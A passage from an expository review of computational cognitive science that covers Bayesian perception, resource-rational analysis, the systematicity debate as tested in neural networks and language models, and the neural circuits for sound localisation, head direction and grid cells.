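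Their second experiment tested new amounts of scatter, some between two practised amounts and others outside the practised range. The median scores were about 0.85 inside the range and 0.35 to 0.40 outside it. A pure table would have scored zero in both cases, and an observer with a correct model of the task should have done equally well in both. A model that learned a straight-line rule and another that stored examples both fitted worse than a Bayesian model. Lin and colleagues suggest that people learn an approximation that works well close to their past experience. This is a reasonable reading, but as they acknowledge, a transfer test does not identify the algorithm that produces the approximation.

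### How neurons might carry uncertainty

Ernst and Banks pointed out that the brain may not need to calculate variances. They imagined one group of neurons that responds to visible height and another to felt height, with each neuron most active at its own preferred height. A clear view produces a narrow peak of activity, and a poor view produces a broad one. If the brain multiplies the two groups' patterns point by point, the result peaks closer to the narrower one.

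In 2006, Wei Ji Ma, Jeffrey Beck, Peter Latham and Alexandre Pouget proposed an even simpler scheme, called *probabilistic population codes*. *The Redemption of Noise* (Echeveste and Lengyel, 2018) explains how it works. Neurons respond a little differently each time to the same stimulus, so any particular pattern of activity could have come from several stimuli, and it implies a likelihood for every possible one. The right way to combine independent evidence is to multiply the likelihoods, and Ma and colleagues proved that under certain conditions neurons can do this just by adding their activity.

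In the simplest case, neurons have bell-shaped responses of equal width and fire independently and at random. The best estimate of the height is then the average preferred height of the neurons that fired, counting each neuron once per spike, and its variance is inversely proportional to the number of spikes. Suppose sight produces 40 spikes with an average preferred height of 56 mm, and touch produces 10 with an average of 51 mm. The average of all 50 is 55 mm, the same answer that weights of 0.8 and 0.2 gave earlier, but the circuit reaches it without calculating any weights.

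One condition is that the variance of a neuron's activity stays proportional to its average when irrelevant features such as contrast change. Echeveste and Lengyel report that real neurons sometimes violate this. The theory depends more on whether a simple weighted sum of the neurons' activity can recover the stimulus, whatever the irrelevant features are. Recordings have supported this, but the tests varied at most one irrelevant feature, and theoretical work suggests that it could fail when more of them vary.

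In rival *sampling* theories, such as the one in *Sampling-based Bayesian inference in recurrent circuits of stochastic spiking neurons* (2023), the activity at each moment represents one possible value of the stimulus, and the spread of those values over time represents the brain's uncertainty. Hénaff, Boundy-Singer and colleagues (2020), in *Representation of visual uncertainty through neural gain variability*, propose another code, in which the average strength of the response represents the stimulus and variation in how strongly neurons amplify their input represents the uncertainty. They recorded from two visual areas in macaques and found that this variation changed with the uncertainty of the stimulus.

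The claim that the brain carries information about uncertainty has more support than any particular account of how it encodes that information. *Motion direction is represented as a bimodal probability distribution* (2023) describes a brain-imaging study that estimated uncertainty from activity in people's visual cortex. The estimates predicted how variable people's answers would be, even when the stimulus stayed the same. In monkeys, a brain region called MSTd responds to both visual motion and signals from the inner ear. *Decoding self-motion* (2026) reports that when vision becomes less reliable, the weights for the two senses inferred from MSTd activity change, and that these weights are related to those inferred from the animal's behaviour.

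Activity in MSTd and another region, VIP, is closely related to how well monkeys combine the two senses, but experiments that inactivate these regions have complicated the search for a mechanism. *Cross-Modal Plasticity during Self-Motion Perception* (2023) reports that inactivating MSTd greatly impaired judgements of direction from vision and slightly impaired those from the inner ear, while inactivating large parts of VIP on both sides of the brain caused no deficit. VIP may carry the combined information without contributing to the judgements, or other regions may take over when it is inactivated.

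### Optimal for some prior

Ernst and Banks had little freedom to adjust their predictions. Many Bayesian modellers have much more, because they choose a *prior*, which gives the probability of each state of the world before any evidence, and a *cost function*, which gives the penalty for each kind of mistake. The critics' main complaint is that modellers often choose these after seeing the data.

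In a standard detection task, an observer receives a signal strength x, which averages 0 when there is only noise and 1 when there is a signal, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. If signals are present half the time and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the observer should report a signal whenever x is above 0.5. Suppose a person reports a signal only when x is above 1. At x = 1, the evidence favours a signal by a factor of e^0.5, or about 1.65. The person's behaviour is therefore optimal for someone who believes that signals are present only 38 per cent of the time, or for someone who believes they are present half the time but considers a false alarm 1.65 times as bad as a miss. Maloney and Zhang note that in this task, a rule is optimal for some prior unless another rule makes fewer mistakes of one kind without making more of the other. If a modeller can choose the prior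 freely, calling the person optimal therefore excludes very little behaviour.

In 2011, Matt Jones and Bradley Love argued that much Bayesian research neither measured the environment nor investigated mechanisms, and compared it to behaviourism. Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis, two of the critics who speak of "just-so stories", wrote in 2012 that simpler non-Bayesian rules often predicted the same behaviour. In 2013, Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis wrote that researchers tended to report tasks on which people looked optimal, and that models of different tasks used different rules for turning probabilities into choices. Maloney and Zhang, who use Bayesian models themselves, agree that many applications to perception and action amount to fitting a model after the fact.

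There is also plenty of evidence that people are not optimal. In 2018, Dobromir Rahnev and Rachel Denison reviewed a long list of departures from optimality in perceptual decisions, and recommended that researchers stop asking whether perception is optimal and instead build models of what observers do. People often fall short of optimal when researchers fix the prior and costs in advance, but leaving them open makes it too easy for behavior to count as optimal. Experiments like the one with the bars avoid this flexibility, but they cover a small part of what the brain does.

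### Learning from mistakes

Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths answered in 2020 with *resource-rational analysis*, also called bounded rational analysis. They assume that the mind makes the best use of limited time, memory and energy. A modeller therefore looks for the procedure that best balances the quality of its answers against the resources it uses. John Anderson had included as few of these limits as possible in his analysis because he feared making arbitrary assumptions about hidden mechanisms.

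Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Closing the Loop in Cognitive Science*, argues that this approach is useful because of the departures from the optimum. Two students who give the same right answer in an exam have probably both learned it, but the same wrong answer suggests cheating. Likewise, a mind and a model that both behave optimally may have nothing else in common, whereas a shared mistake is a clue that they work in the same way. This develops Simon's point that a system's behavior reveals its internal structure where adaptation fails. Fleig-Goldstein compares the method to the discovery of Neptune, which astronomers predicted from small errors in the calculated orbit of Uranus.

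His main example is how people learn categories. Someone who wants to know which insects sting could consider every way of grouping the insects seen so far and use Bayes' theorem to update the probability of each grouping. This quickly becomes impossible, since just ten insects can be grouped in 115,975 ways. Anderson proposed that people keep only the most probable grouping after each new insect. Adam Sanborn, Griffiths and Daniel Navarro thought this choice was arbitrary and compared it with a family of methods called *particle filters*, which keep a fixed number of groupings, chosen at random according to their probabilities. A filter that kept 100 groupings came fairly close to the ideal, but the filter that best matched people kept only one.

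The one-grouping filter also reproduced two mistakes that people make. Their answers depend on the order in which they see the examples, because they can't easily return to a grouping they have dropped. And if one grouping has a probability of 90 per cent and another 10 per cent, about 10 per cent of people choose the unlikely one. As a result, people are right only 82 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent if everyone chose the more likely grouping.

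Thomas Icard then asked why people would keep only one grouping. In his simulations, keeping a second was worthwhile only if it used resources worth less than 1 to 2 per cent of the difference in payoff between a right and a wrong prediction. Choosing the most probable grouping did slightly better than choosing at random, a gain worth 2 to 3 per cent of that difference. Icard suggested that the brain is naturally noisy, and that removing the noise would take resources worth more than this gain.

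This gives a more detailed hypothesis about the algorithm than Anderson's original method could. But Icard derived both costs by assuming that people use their resources optimally, so the costs can't also be evidence that people do. Astronomers could look for Neptune through a telescope, but nobody has yet measured the cost of a second grouping. Fleig-Goldstein accepts that many causes could explain any discrepancy. He also says that, to guard against ad hoc explanations, the costs should be shown to improve predictions in other tasks, and that this hasn't been done yet. Sanborn and colleagues compared only approximations to the Bayesian ideal, and people with limited resources might do better with a completely different procedure.

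Resource limits make the method more informative if they are measured separately from the mistakes they are meant to explain. Ernst and Banks separately measured the noise in each sense, which limited their observers, and including it made their prediction precise enough to fail. If a modeller instead infers a limit from the mistakes themselves, the method just becomes harder to refute, since almost any mistake is optimal if avoiding it takes enough effort. Researchers could test the account of categories by paying people more for correct answers. If people keep only one grouping because a second isn't worth the effort, a large enough reward should make them keep more, and the order of the examples should then matter less. If that didn't happen, a modeller could still say that keeping a second grouping takes more effort than anyone had thought, unless an earlier experiment had already measured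 that effort.

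## Understanding new sentences: the argument that thought needs symbols

The research on memory and perception began with how well people do a task. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Jerry Fodor, a philosopher, and Zenon Pylyshyn, who had taken part in the debate over mental images, started instead from the fact that certain abilities seem to come together. Anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". They concluded that thoughts have parts and a grammar, much as sentences do. They were arguing against *connectionism*, the theory that the mind is a neural network.

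### The argument from systematicity

Their argument has five steps:

1. Language is *systematic*: people who can understand a sentence can also understand others that rearrange its words.
2. Understanding a sentence involves having the thought it expresses, so thought is systematic too.
3. This is no accident, so a theory of the mind has to explain it.
4. The explanation is that the mind builds such thoughts from the same parts, that each part keeps roughly the same meaning wherever it occurs, and that mental processes respond to how the parts are arranged.
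5. Connectionist networks have no such parts. So either the mind is not a network, or the network merely implements a system of symbols, as the circuits of a computer do.

To support the first step, Fodor and Pylyshyn compared a native speaker with someone who memorises a phrase book. The memoriser might know how to say "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" but not know how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers never have gaps like this in their grammar, although they do in their vocabulary, where a person can know "cat" without knowing "deciduous conifer". Fodor and Pylyshyn were prepared to bet that animals are systematic too. An animal that can learn to choose the picture in which a square is larger than a triangle should also be able to learn to choose the one in which the triangle is larger.

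The last step depends on how networks represented facts. Some used a separate unit for each whole fact. Others split a fact such as "John loves the girl" into features such as "John-agent" and "the-girl-patient", where the agent loves and the patient is loved. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that splitting facts doesn't help if each feature is indivisible, because "John-agent" then has no more in common with "John-patient" than with "has-a-handle". A network could easily have "John-agent" and lack "John-patient".

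An information claim follows from the task alone. Any system that can answer questions about who loves whom must be in a different state after each of the two sentences, just as a counter needs a different state for each count. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued for a stronger conclusion, which is an algorithm claim, that the states contain reusable parts and that thinking operates on those parts.

### From sufficient to necessary

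The fourth step moves from what is sufficient to what is necessary. A mind that builds its thoughts from reusable parts could well be systematic, but it doesn't follow that every systematic mind builds them that way. Fodor and Pylyshyn defended the step by writing, of explanations for systematicity, that "there don't seem to be any others on offer". That was a fair reason to prefer their theory in 1988, but it isn't a proof, and a new explanation could overturn it.

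Reusable parts do not guarantee systematicity either. A programmer could write a symbolic program whose grammar allows "John" only as a subject. The program would have parts and a syntax, but it could not represent the girl loving John. Fodor and Pylyshyn therefore also need to assume that the mind's grammar treats names and nouns alike. They demanded that connectionists specify a mechanism that makes every network systematic, and one can also ask them for a mechanism that makes every symbolic system systematic.

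Learning might be such a mechanism. If training rewards a network for handling many different arrangements of the same words, the network may become systematic even if nobody built symbols into it. Experiments are needed to find out whether this happens and what the network then contains.

### How a network can combine words and roles

A year before the argument appeared, Paul Smolensky's *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems* had described a way for networks to represent structure. Networks represent words as vectors, which are lists of numbers. If a network only adds the vectors for "John" and "girl", it gets the same total for "John loves the girl" as for "the girl loves John". Smolensky gave each role a vector too, and multiplied every number in the word's vector by every number in the role's vector before adding the results. This produces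 a *tensor product representation*.

Suppose John is (1, 2), the girl is (3, 1), the role of lover is (1, 1) and the role of beloved is (1, −1). Leaving out the verb, the two sentences are:

John loves the girl: (1, 1, 2, 2) + (3, −3, 1, −1) = (4, −2, 3, 1)

The girl loves John: (3, 3, 1, 1) + (1, −1, 2, −2) = (4, 2, 3, −1)

The totals now differ, and a network can recover the words from them. To find the lover in the first sentence, it multiplies each pair of numbers by (1, 1), adds the two products and halves the sum. The pair (4, −2) gives 1 and the pair (3, 1) gives 2, so the lover is (1, 2), which is John. Using (1, −1) instead gives (3, 1), which is the girl. The recovery is exact here because the two role vectors are at right angles.

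The network uses the same vector for John in both sentences, so it needs no new vector to put him in a new role. But none of the four numbers in the total stands for John. Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected in 1990 that the vector for John is therefore not really present in the total in the way that the word "John" is present in a written sentence, so it cannot cause anything.

Smolensky's method shows that a network can have reusable parts, but not that training will produce them. Phillips and Halford found that two common types of network were worse than people at generalising to new cases with the same structure. Networks designed around tensor products did not have this limitation.

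### Training on new combinations

In 2018, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni published a test called SCAN, in which a network translates commands into actions, such as "walk twice" into WALK WALK. In one version, the training examples combined other verbs with words like "twice" and "left", but included "jump" only by itself. A person who knew the other commands would immediately understand "jump twice". The networks did almost perfectly on randomly selected new commands, but got nearly all the new combinations with "jump" wrong.

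Networks also made this kind of mistake with English. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen in which networks translated sentences into representations of their meaning. Networks that had seen "hedgehog" only as a subject often made errors when it was an object. These failures fit Fodor and Pylyshyn's prediction well, because the networks had gaps even though their training data was systematic.

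Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, changed the training by giving their network a stream of different tasks, each of which required it to combine known parts in new ways. This is called *meta-learning*, or learning how to learn. Because words changed their meanings from one task to the next, memorising the meanings was useless, and the network had to work them out from a few examples and then combine them. They concluded that their network was as systematic as people are, and that this met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge.

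People are not perfectly systematic, however. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) reports that people in such experiments use shortcuts that depart from strict rules, and that meta-trained networks match the variety of their answers better than purely symbolic models do. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* reports that a meta-trained network could handle combinations of colours and animals missing from its study examples and, like people, did better when related examples came in blocks than when they were mixed.

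These results weaken the argument in two ways. People tend to be systematic but aren't always, so an explanation that implies perfect systematicity predicts too much. Suitable training can also produce systematicity in a standard network, and Fodor and Pylyshyn had said that nobody had proposed a mechanism of this kind. But Lake and Baroni optimised their network specifically for this skill, and we can't tell from its success whether it learned to use something like symbols.

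### Abstract variables in language models

In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) looked inside the language model Llama3-70B as it completed word sequences that followed one of two rules. In an ABA sequence, such as "dog cup dog", the third word repeats the first, and in an ABB sequence, such as "cup dog dog", it repeats the second. After two complete examples of one rule, the model finished a third sequence correctly 95 per cent of the time, although the words were arbitrary.

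Yang and colleagues studied the model's *attention heads*, components that copy information from one position in the text to another. They proposed that the model works in three stages. First, some heads label each word with a variable, A or B, according to which earlier word it matches. Other heads then predict the next variable from the pattern of labels, and a third group retrieves the word that goes with that variable.

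The researchers tested this by intervening on the heads. "Dog cup dog" and "cup dog dog" end in the same word, but that word stands for A in the first and B in the second. When the researchers copied the relevant heads' output from one prompt into the other, the model's preference shifted towards the answer that fitted the other rule. When they disabled the heads that mattered most, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero, whereas disabling other heads in the same layers had no such effect until almost all of them were disabled.

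This is good evidence that the model carries information about the rule in a form largely independent of the words. It is weaker evidence for variables, because with only two rules, a signal that means "the next item is A" has the same effects as one that means "repeat the first word". The labels were also not perfectly abstract, since the outputs of the first two groups of heads still carried traces of the particular words.

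Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small transformers from scratch on a similar task. These networks developed the first group of heads but not the other two. Instead, they applied the rule by gradually rotating the vectors that held the two candidate words until the right one was in position to become the output. Similar functional requirements therefore led to two different algorithms.

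Li and Webb also measured how often they could make a network follow the opposite rule by adding the average difference between its ABA and ABB activations. This *flip rate* depended on the variety in the training data:

| Training data | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| 50 words, two rules | 0% |
| 100 words, two rules | 5% |
| 100 words, ten rules | 95% |
| 500 or more words, two rules | close to 100% |

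The networks with 100 words and two rules still completed new sequences correctly, apparently by using simpler statistics. Much longer training eventually raised their flip rate too. In another experiment, each word appeared only as A or only as B during training. Accuracy on ordinary tests stayed near the maximum, but the flip rate fell almost to zero. When Li and Webb swapped the words' roles, networks with 100-word vocabularies failed, but those with much larger vocabularies did well.

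The design of the network mattered much less. Even a plain network without attention reached a flip rate of 100 per cent in all five runs, though nobody knows how it carries out the rule. The symbol-like mechanism seems to come from having to succeed in a wide range of situations. A low flip rate doesn't prove that the mechanism is absent, since a network might encode the rule in a form that this intervention misses.

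### Binding words to roles

A model given "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" has to keep track of who loves what. A conventional computer program would store each pair and retrieve it equally reliably from anywhere in the list. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found that language models use less tidy methods. To answer who loves pie, a model may use the pair's position in the list, the word "pie" itself, or a direct pointer to the answer.

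To separate the three methods, Gur-Arieh and colleagues copied activations from a run on a rearranged list, so that each method predicted a different answer. In lists of 20 pairs or triples, position determined the answer at the beginning and end, but accounted for only about 20 per cent of a small model's behaviour in the middle. There, the model relied more on the other two methods. The same pattern appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion weights. A formula combining all three methods closely matched the probabilities the models gave to possible next words.

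McCoy and colleagues tested directly for tensor products. They fitted an equation of Smolensky's kind to a network's vectors, replaced the vectors with the equation's output, and checked whether the network still gave the right answers. They did this with GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and grammar. With the best choice of roles, average accuracy was never more than 2.4 percentage points below the model's own. An equation that recorded which words were present but not their roles did worse on every task.

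They could also edit single parts. Given "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the vector for "polite" describing the object and added the one for "polite" describing the subject. The model then responded as if it had read "The polite economists stopped the tourists". In one grammar task, moving adjectives like this worked 98 per cent of the time, and the average over 31 kinds of edit was 90 per cent. This largely answers Fodor and McLaughlin's objection, because changing one part of the total changes the model's behaviour in the way you would expect from that part's role.

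Another experiment tested whether networks store pairings such as "John-agent" as indivisible features. McCoy and colleagues fitted their equation without any examples of certain pairings, such as a particular noun as the subject, then tested it on those pairings. If a network stored each pairing this way, the other examples would give no clue to the missing ones. For almost every network, the equation did clearly better on the missing pairings than it could have without such clues, though not for GPT-OSS on arithmetic.

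The method requires researchers to guess the roles in advance, and a successful equation describes the vectors without showing how the network produces or uses them. The best roles were also not always grammatical. For the vectors of full stops after complex sentences, roles based on position in the sentence worked much better than roles based on syntax.

McCoy and colleagues also point out that a network might develop reusable parts only for the combinations it sees in training. It would then have the right kind of representation but still fail on new combinations. Their experiment can't rule this out, because they withheld pairings from the equation, not from the network.

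### Refutation or support?

Griffiths and colleagues think the success of neural networks undermines the argument for symbolic minds. In their view, symbols describe the problems that people and networks have to solve, which is Marr's computational level, while networks increasingly explain how people solve them. Yang and colleagues write that their results can also be read as vindicating the claim that reasoning needs symbols of some form, innate or learned. Some researchers have contributed to both lines of work. Thomas McCoy and Taylor Webb, who worked on several of the studies of symbol-like mechanisms, also co-wrote the paper with Griffiths.

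The networks refute the claim, which Gary Marcus and others have made, that a network needs built-in symbols to reason abstractly. Children may still need them, because a child learns from perhaps 10 to 100 million words, while language models train on trillions.

Fodor and Pylyshyn's conclusion holds up better because they allowed for networks that implement symbols. They also made their prediction decades before anyone could look inside a language model. Researchers have since found reusable parts in many successful networks, but these parts are only approximately symbolic, and nobody has shown that they are necessary. Li and Webb's networks with small vocabularies could complete new sequences with little sign of such parts. The evidence best supports McCoy and colleagues' view that networks come close to being symbol systems.

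We could separate the two readings by testing whether the imperfections matter. If a model merely implements symbols, making its vectors exactly symbolic should do no harm. McCoy and colleagues have some evidence of this kind. They trained a separate network to reconstruct complex sentences from GPT-OSS's vectors for full stops, and it was right 71 per cent of the time with the original vectors but 96 per cent with the tidied ones. That suggests the imperfections are noise, at least for this purpose. But GPT-OSS itself may use them for something else, such as recording shades of meaning. If tidying the vectors made the model worse at ordinary language, it would be relying partly on the part that isn't symbolic.

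Testing whether reusable parts are necessary requires leaving some combinations out of the networks' training data. Researchers could train many networks of different designs this way, see which ones handle the missing combinations as well as people do, and then look for reusable parts in each. A single network that succeeded without such parts would show that they aren't necessary, provided the search was good enough to have found them.

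## Hearing and navigation: neural circuits predicted before they were found

Fodor and Pylyshyn predicted that minds contain reusable parts, but not what those parts would look like in a brain. Some theorists of hearing and navigation proposed whole circuits, long before anyone could trace the real circuits. Their proposals are mechanism claims, the strongest of the four grades, and researchers have since examined several of them.

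### Jeffress's delay lines

A sound from the right reaches the right ear slightly before the left. If the ears are 20 cm apart and the source is 30 degrees to the right, the sound travels about 10 cm further to the left ear, which takes about 0.3 milliseconds. A nerve impulse lasts longer than that, yet people can detect differences in arrival time of around 0.01 milliseconds.

In 1948, the psychologist Lloyd Jeffress proposed a circuit that could measure these delays. It has a row of neurons called *coincidence detectors*, each of which responds most when impulses from the two ears arrive together. Two nerve fibres, one from each ear's side of the head, run along the row from opposite ends. Impulses take time to travel, so the fibres act as *delay lines*.

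Suppose there are seven detectors, numbered from the left, and an impulse takes 0.05 milliseconds to get from one to the next. A sound reaches the right ear 0.3 milliseconds before the left. The impulse from the right ear enters at detector 7 and takes six steps, or 0.3 milliseconds, to reach detector 1. The impulse from the left ear is just entering there, so detector 1 receives both at once. If the sound comes from straight ahead, each impulse takes three steps and they meet at detector 4. The direction of the sound determines which neuron is most active, an arrangement that researchers call a *place code*.

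The task doesn't require Jeffress's design, since a computer could record the two arrival times and subtract one from the other. The design becomes attractive only if we add that neurons have no clock to record arrival times, that impulses travel slowly, and that some neurons can detect coincidences to within a fraction of a millisecond. Impulses travel at about the right speed for the circuit to fit in a brain. At 4 metres per second, a delay of 0.05 milliseconds takes 0.2 mm of fibre, and the whole row is 1.2 mm long.

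Forty years later, Catherine Carr and Masakazu Konishi found a circuit of this kind in the barn owl, which can catch mice in total darkness by sound. In papers published in 1988 and 1990, they described fibres from the two sides entering a layer of the owl's brainstem from opposite faces and running past each other. The deeper they recorded along a fibre, the later the impulses arrived. The neurons in between responded most when impulses from both ears arrived together. Jeffress had correctly predicted the parts of the owl's circuit, their arrangement and what each one does.

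### Neurons tuned to impossible delays

Mammals turned out to be different. Jeffress's design needs detectors for every delay the animal's head can produce. In 2001, David McAlpine, Dan Jiang and Alan Palmer reported that many neurons in the guinea pig's midbrain responded most to delays longer than its head can produce. Neurons tuned to lower sound frequencies also preferred longer delays.

The following year, Antje Brand, Benedikt Grothe and colleagues, including McAlpine, recorded from neurons in the brainstem of gerbils. When they blocked the inhibition these neurons receive, the preferred delays shifted towards zero. They concluded that precisely timed inhibition, not fibre length, sets the delay.

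A neuron tuned to a delay that never occurs can still be useful, because a neuron is least informative near its peak, where its response hardly changes. Suppose a neuron's firing rate in response to a 500 Hz tone varies between 0 and 100 impulses per second, as a cosine wave of the delay. If the rate peaks at a delay of zero, moving the source so that the delay changes from 0 to 0.05 milliseconds lowers the rate from 100 to 99.4. If it peaks at a delay of 0.25 milliseconds, the same movement raises the rate from 85 to 90, a change about eight times as large. The brain could then locate the sound with a *two-channel* code, which compares two large groups of neurons, one on each side of the brain, and needs no row of detectors or map. If the group that responds more to sounds from the right is more active, the sound is on the right, and the size of the difference shows how far.

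Owls and gerbils therefore seemed to solve the same problem with different circuits. Nicol Harper and McAlpine proposed an explanation in *Optimal neural population coding of an auditory spatial cue* (2004). They assumed that the brain should represent the delays an animal naturally encounters as accurately as possible, and used a model of noisy neurons to work out which preferred delays would achieve this. The answer depended on head size and sound frequency. For small heads or low frequencies, the best code tends towards two groups of neurons tuned to delays outside the natural range, while for large heads or high frequencies it spreads the preferred delays evenly within that range.

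A gerbil's head produces delays between the ears of up to about 0.12 milliseconds either way. A 500 Hz tone has a cycle of 2 milliseconds, so the whole range covers only about 12 per cent of a cycle, and a neuron's response is most useful if its steepest part falls there. The barn owl uses frequencies of 5,000 Hz and above, and its delays reach about 0.2 milliseconds either way. At 5,000 Hz a cycle lasts 0.2 milliseconds, so a neuron's response rises and falls twice across the range. Two groups of neurons could not distinguish directions whose delays differ by a whole cycle, and neither group would have its steepest slope everywhere it was needed.

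Harper and McAlpine already knew what the circuits of owls and small mammals looked like, so the theory's match to them was weak evidence. The theory also predicted that many species should use both codes, depending on frequency, with the human brain switching at about 400 Hz, and that intermediate frequencies should produce arrangements nobody had described. Harper, Scott and colleagues checked these predictions against recordings from macaques, guinea pigs, cats, gerbils and kangaroo rats in *The neural code for auditory space depends on sound frequency* (2015). They found that the same species appears to use different arrangements at different frequencies, and described this as the first evidence for the untested predictions. Nobody has confirmed the 400 Hz switch by recording from human neurons.

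Researchers still dispute how later parts of the brain use these neurons' signals, because knowing which delays the neurons prefer does not settle the question. Those later parts could compare the two sides' total activity or use the whole pattern. The source of the delay in mammals is also uncertain. In 2015, Tom Franken, Philip Joris and colleagues recorded from inside the gerbil's neurons and could not explain their results by timed inhibition or any other existing model. They attributed the delay to the way a neuron's own electrical properties interact with the input it has just received. All these accounts include coincidence detection. The distinctive parts of Jeffress's proposal, the delay lines and the map, have clear support in the owl but not in small mammals.

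### A compass made of neurons

An animal that walks in the dark has to keep track of which way it is facing by adding up its turns. Any system that does this must carry certain information. It needs a different state for each heading it can distinguish, and a full turn has to bring it back to the state it started from. A computer could meet this requirement with a single number that resets at 360 degrees. In the 1990s, theorists proposed that brains meet it with a *ring attractor*, which works as follows:

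1. Each neuron has a preferred heading. In a diagram, the neurons form a circle, so that the neuron for 350 degrees is close to the one for 0.
2. Neurons with similar preferences excite each other, while broad inhibition suppresses the rest. One group of neighbours wins, and produces a single "bump" of activity.
3. The neurons in the bump keep each other active, so it stays in place when no input arrives. This gives the circuit a memory of its heading.
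4. Two further rings of neurons move the bump. Each neuron in them receives input from the compass neuron at the same angle and sends its output slightly further round, clockwise in one ring and anticlockwise in the other. A right turn excites the clockwise ring, and a faster turn excites it more, so the bump moves at a speed that matches the turn.

*Ring Attractor Dynamics Emerge from a Spiking Model* credits the idea to William Skaggs and colleagues and to Kechen Zhang. They started from experimental findings as well as the task. Researchers had already found neurons in rats that fire when the animal faces a particular direction, wherever it is and even in the dark. The theorists then predicted how these neurons are connected and that the rings that shift the bump exist.

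Testing these predictions in mammals has been difficult, because nobody could measure how the neurons connect to each other. The clearest test came from the fruit fly. In 2015, Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman held a fly's head still under a microscope while it walked on a floating ball that controlled the scene on a surrounding screen. They observed a doughnut-shaped part of the fly's brain that divides into 16 wedges. According to *Spatial Navigation and the Central Complex*, about five or six neighbouring wedges were active at a time. This bump of activity moved round the doughnut as the fly turned, even in darkness, and stayed in place when the fly stopped.

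A moving bump could also appear if the neurons merely copied a heading computed elsewhere in the brain, so it does not establish a ring attractor. In 2017, Sung Soo Kim and colleagues tested this by using light to activate neurons at a different place on the ring, which replaced the fly's own bump with an artificial one. When they turned off the light, the circuit maintained the new bump and moved it naturally. They concluded that local excitation and broad inhibition confine the activity to one place on the ring. *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit*, from the same year, describes how another group of neurons carries the fly's turning speed to the ring and moves the bump. These neurons respond to both heading and turning, and they receive input from the compass neurons and send output back to them, as the theorists had proposed.

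Measurements in flies also contradicted the assumption that an accurate ring needs many neurons. Theorists had expected the bump in a small ring to slide towards a few angles and fail to follow slow turns. In *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables*, Noorman, Hulse and colleagues (2024) measured how far the bump drifted while flies stood still in the dark. The drift was usually close to zero, and there was no sign that the bump tended to settle at particular angles.

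They then worked out how a small ring could do this. In their model, the strength of the connection between two neurons depends on the angle *a* between their preferred headings:

W = J_I + J_E cos *a*

J_E sets the local excitation, and J_I, which is negative, sets the broad inhibition. In an example with six neurons spaced 60 degrees apart and three neighbours active, the bump moves slightly to the right if the activity of the right-hand active neuron rises by one unit and that of the left-hand one falls by one unit. The effects of J_I cancel. The model divides all input by the number of neurons, so the right-hand neuron receives extra input of J_E × (cos 0° − cos 120°) / 6, which is J_E / 4. If J_E is 4, this equals one unit, so the change sustains itself and the bump stays in its new position. If J_E is 3, the extra input is too small and the bump slides back, and if J_E is 6, the input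 is too large and the bump keeps sliding to the right.

A ring of six neurons has three values of J_E that work (12, 4 and 2.4), one for each possible number of active neurons from two to four. At these values the bump can rest at any angle, although each neuron has only one preferred heading. But a small ring is sensitive to noise and to errors in its settings. Noorman and colleagues have shown that a small accurate compass is possible, but not how the fly keeps its own compass in tune.

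Other insects have a similar circuit with different wiring. Pisokas, Heinze and Webb (2020), in *The head direction circuit of two insect species*, modelled the circuit's connections in the fruit fly and the locust, and found that both versions could work as ring attractors. The fly's pattern of inhibition lets its compass respond faster to turns, while extra connections make the locust's compass more resistant to noise. The ring attractor model describes what the two circuits share but doesn't specify their detailed wiring.

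### Why a brain might use grids

In *path integration*, an animal keeps track of its position as well as its heading by starting from a known place and adding up its movements. In 2005, researchers in Norway reported neurons in the rat's brain that seem suited to this. Each of these *grid cells* fires at many places in a room, which form a regular pattern of triangles across the floor. Grid cells come in groups called *modules*. All the cells in a module have the same pattern, shifted by different amounts, and other modules have larger or smaller patterns. Grid cells are in the medial entorhinal cortex, which is connected to the hippocampus. The hippocampus contains *place cells*, which usually fire in only one or a few places.

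Dorrell and Whittington (2026) explain in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* why modules are useful. Suppose an animal moves along a line of 60 positions. It could have 60 place cells, one for each position, or three modules containing 3, 4 and 5 cells. In each module, the activity moves to the next cell at every step and returns to the first cell after the last. Position 17 activates cells 2, 1 and 2, counting from zero, and no other position on the line gives the same combination. The modules need only 12 cells in total, and they are easy to update because each step moves the activity in every module by one cell, wherever the animal is. An irregular code could also represent many positions with few cells, but the brain would have to learn separately how each step changes each combination.

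There is good evidence that grid cells contribute to path integration. In one experiment, researchers removed a type of receptor from part of the brains of mice. This disrupted the mice's grid cells but left other spatial cells intact, and the mice became worse at tasks that need path integration. Theorists have extended the ring attractor to two dimensions. These models need cells that respond both to position on the grid and to direction of movement, and such cells exist. Their connections with ordinary grid cells, estimated from the timing of the cells' impulses, are shifted as the models require.

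### Eleven thousand networks

Trained networks seemed to offer a way to find out whether path integration explains why brains have grids and not some other code. In 2018, Christopher Cueva and Xue-Xin Wei trained networks to work out their position from a series of movements, and found units with grid-like patterns, though these were often square. That year, Andrea Banino and colleagues at DeepMind also reported patterns resembling hexagonal grids in a larger network. Nobody had programmed the grids, so these results looked like evidence that the task produces them.

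Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023), in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, found problems with both. Real grids are hexagonal even in square rooms, and the units in Banino's network had no higher *grid scores*, a measure of hexagonal symmetry, than smoothed random noise. Sorscher and colleagues got much more regular hexagons from a simpler network by keeping its units' activity from going below zero, as firing rates cannot be negative. They also trained the network to report its position through simulated place cells with a *centre-surround* pattern, in which each cell is active at its own location and suppressed in a band around it.

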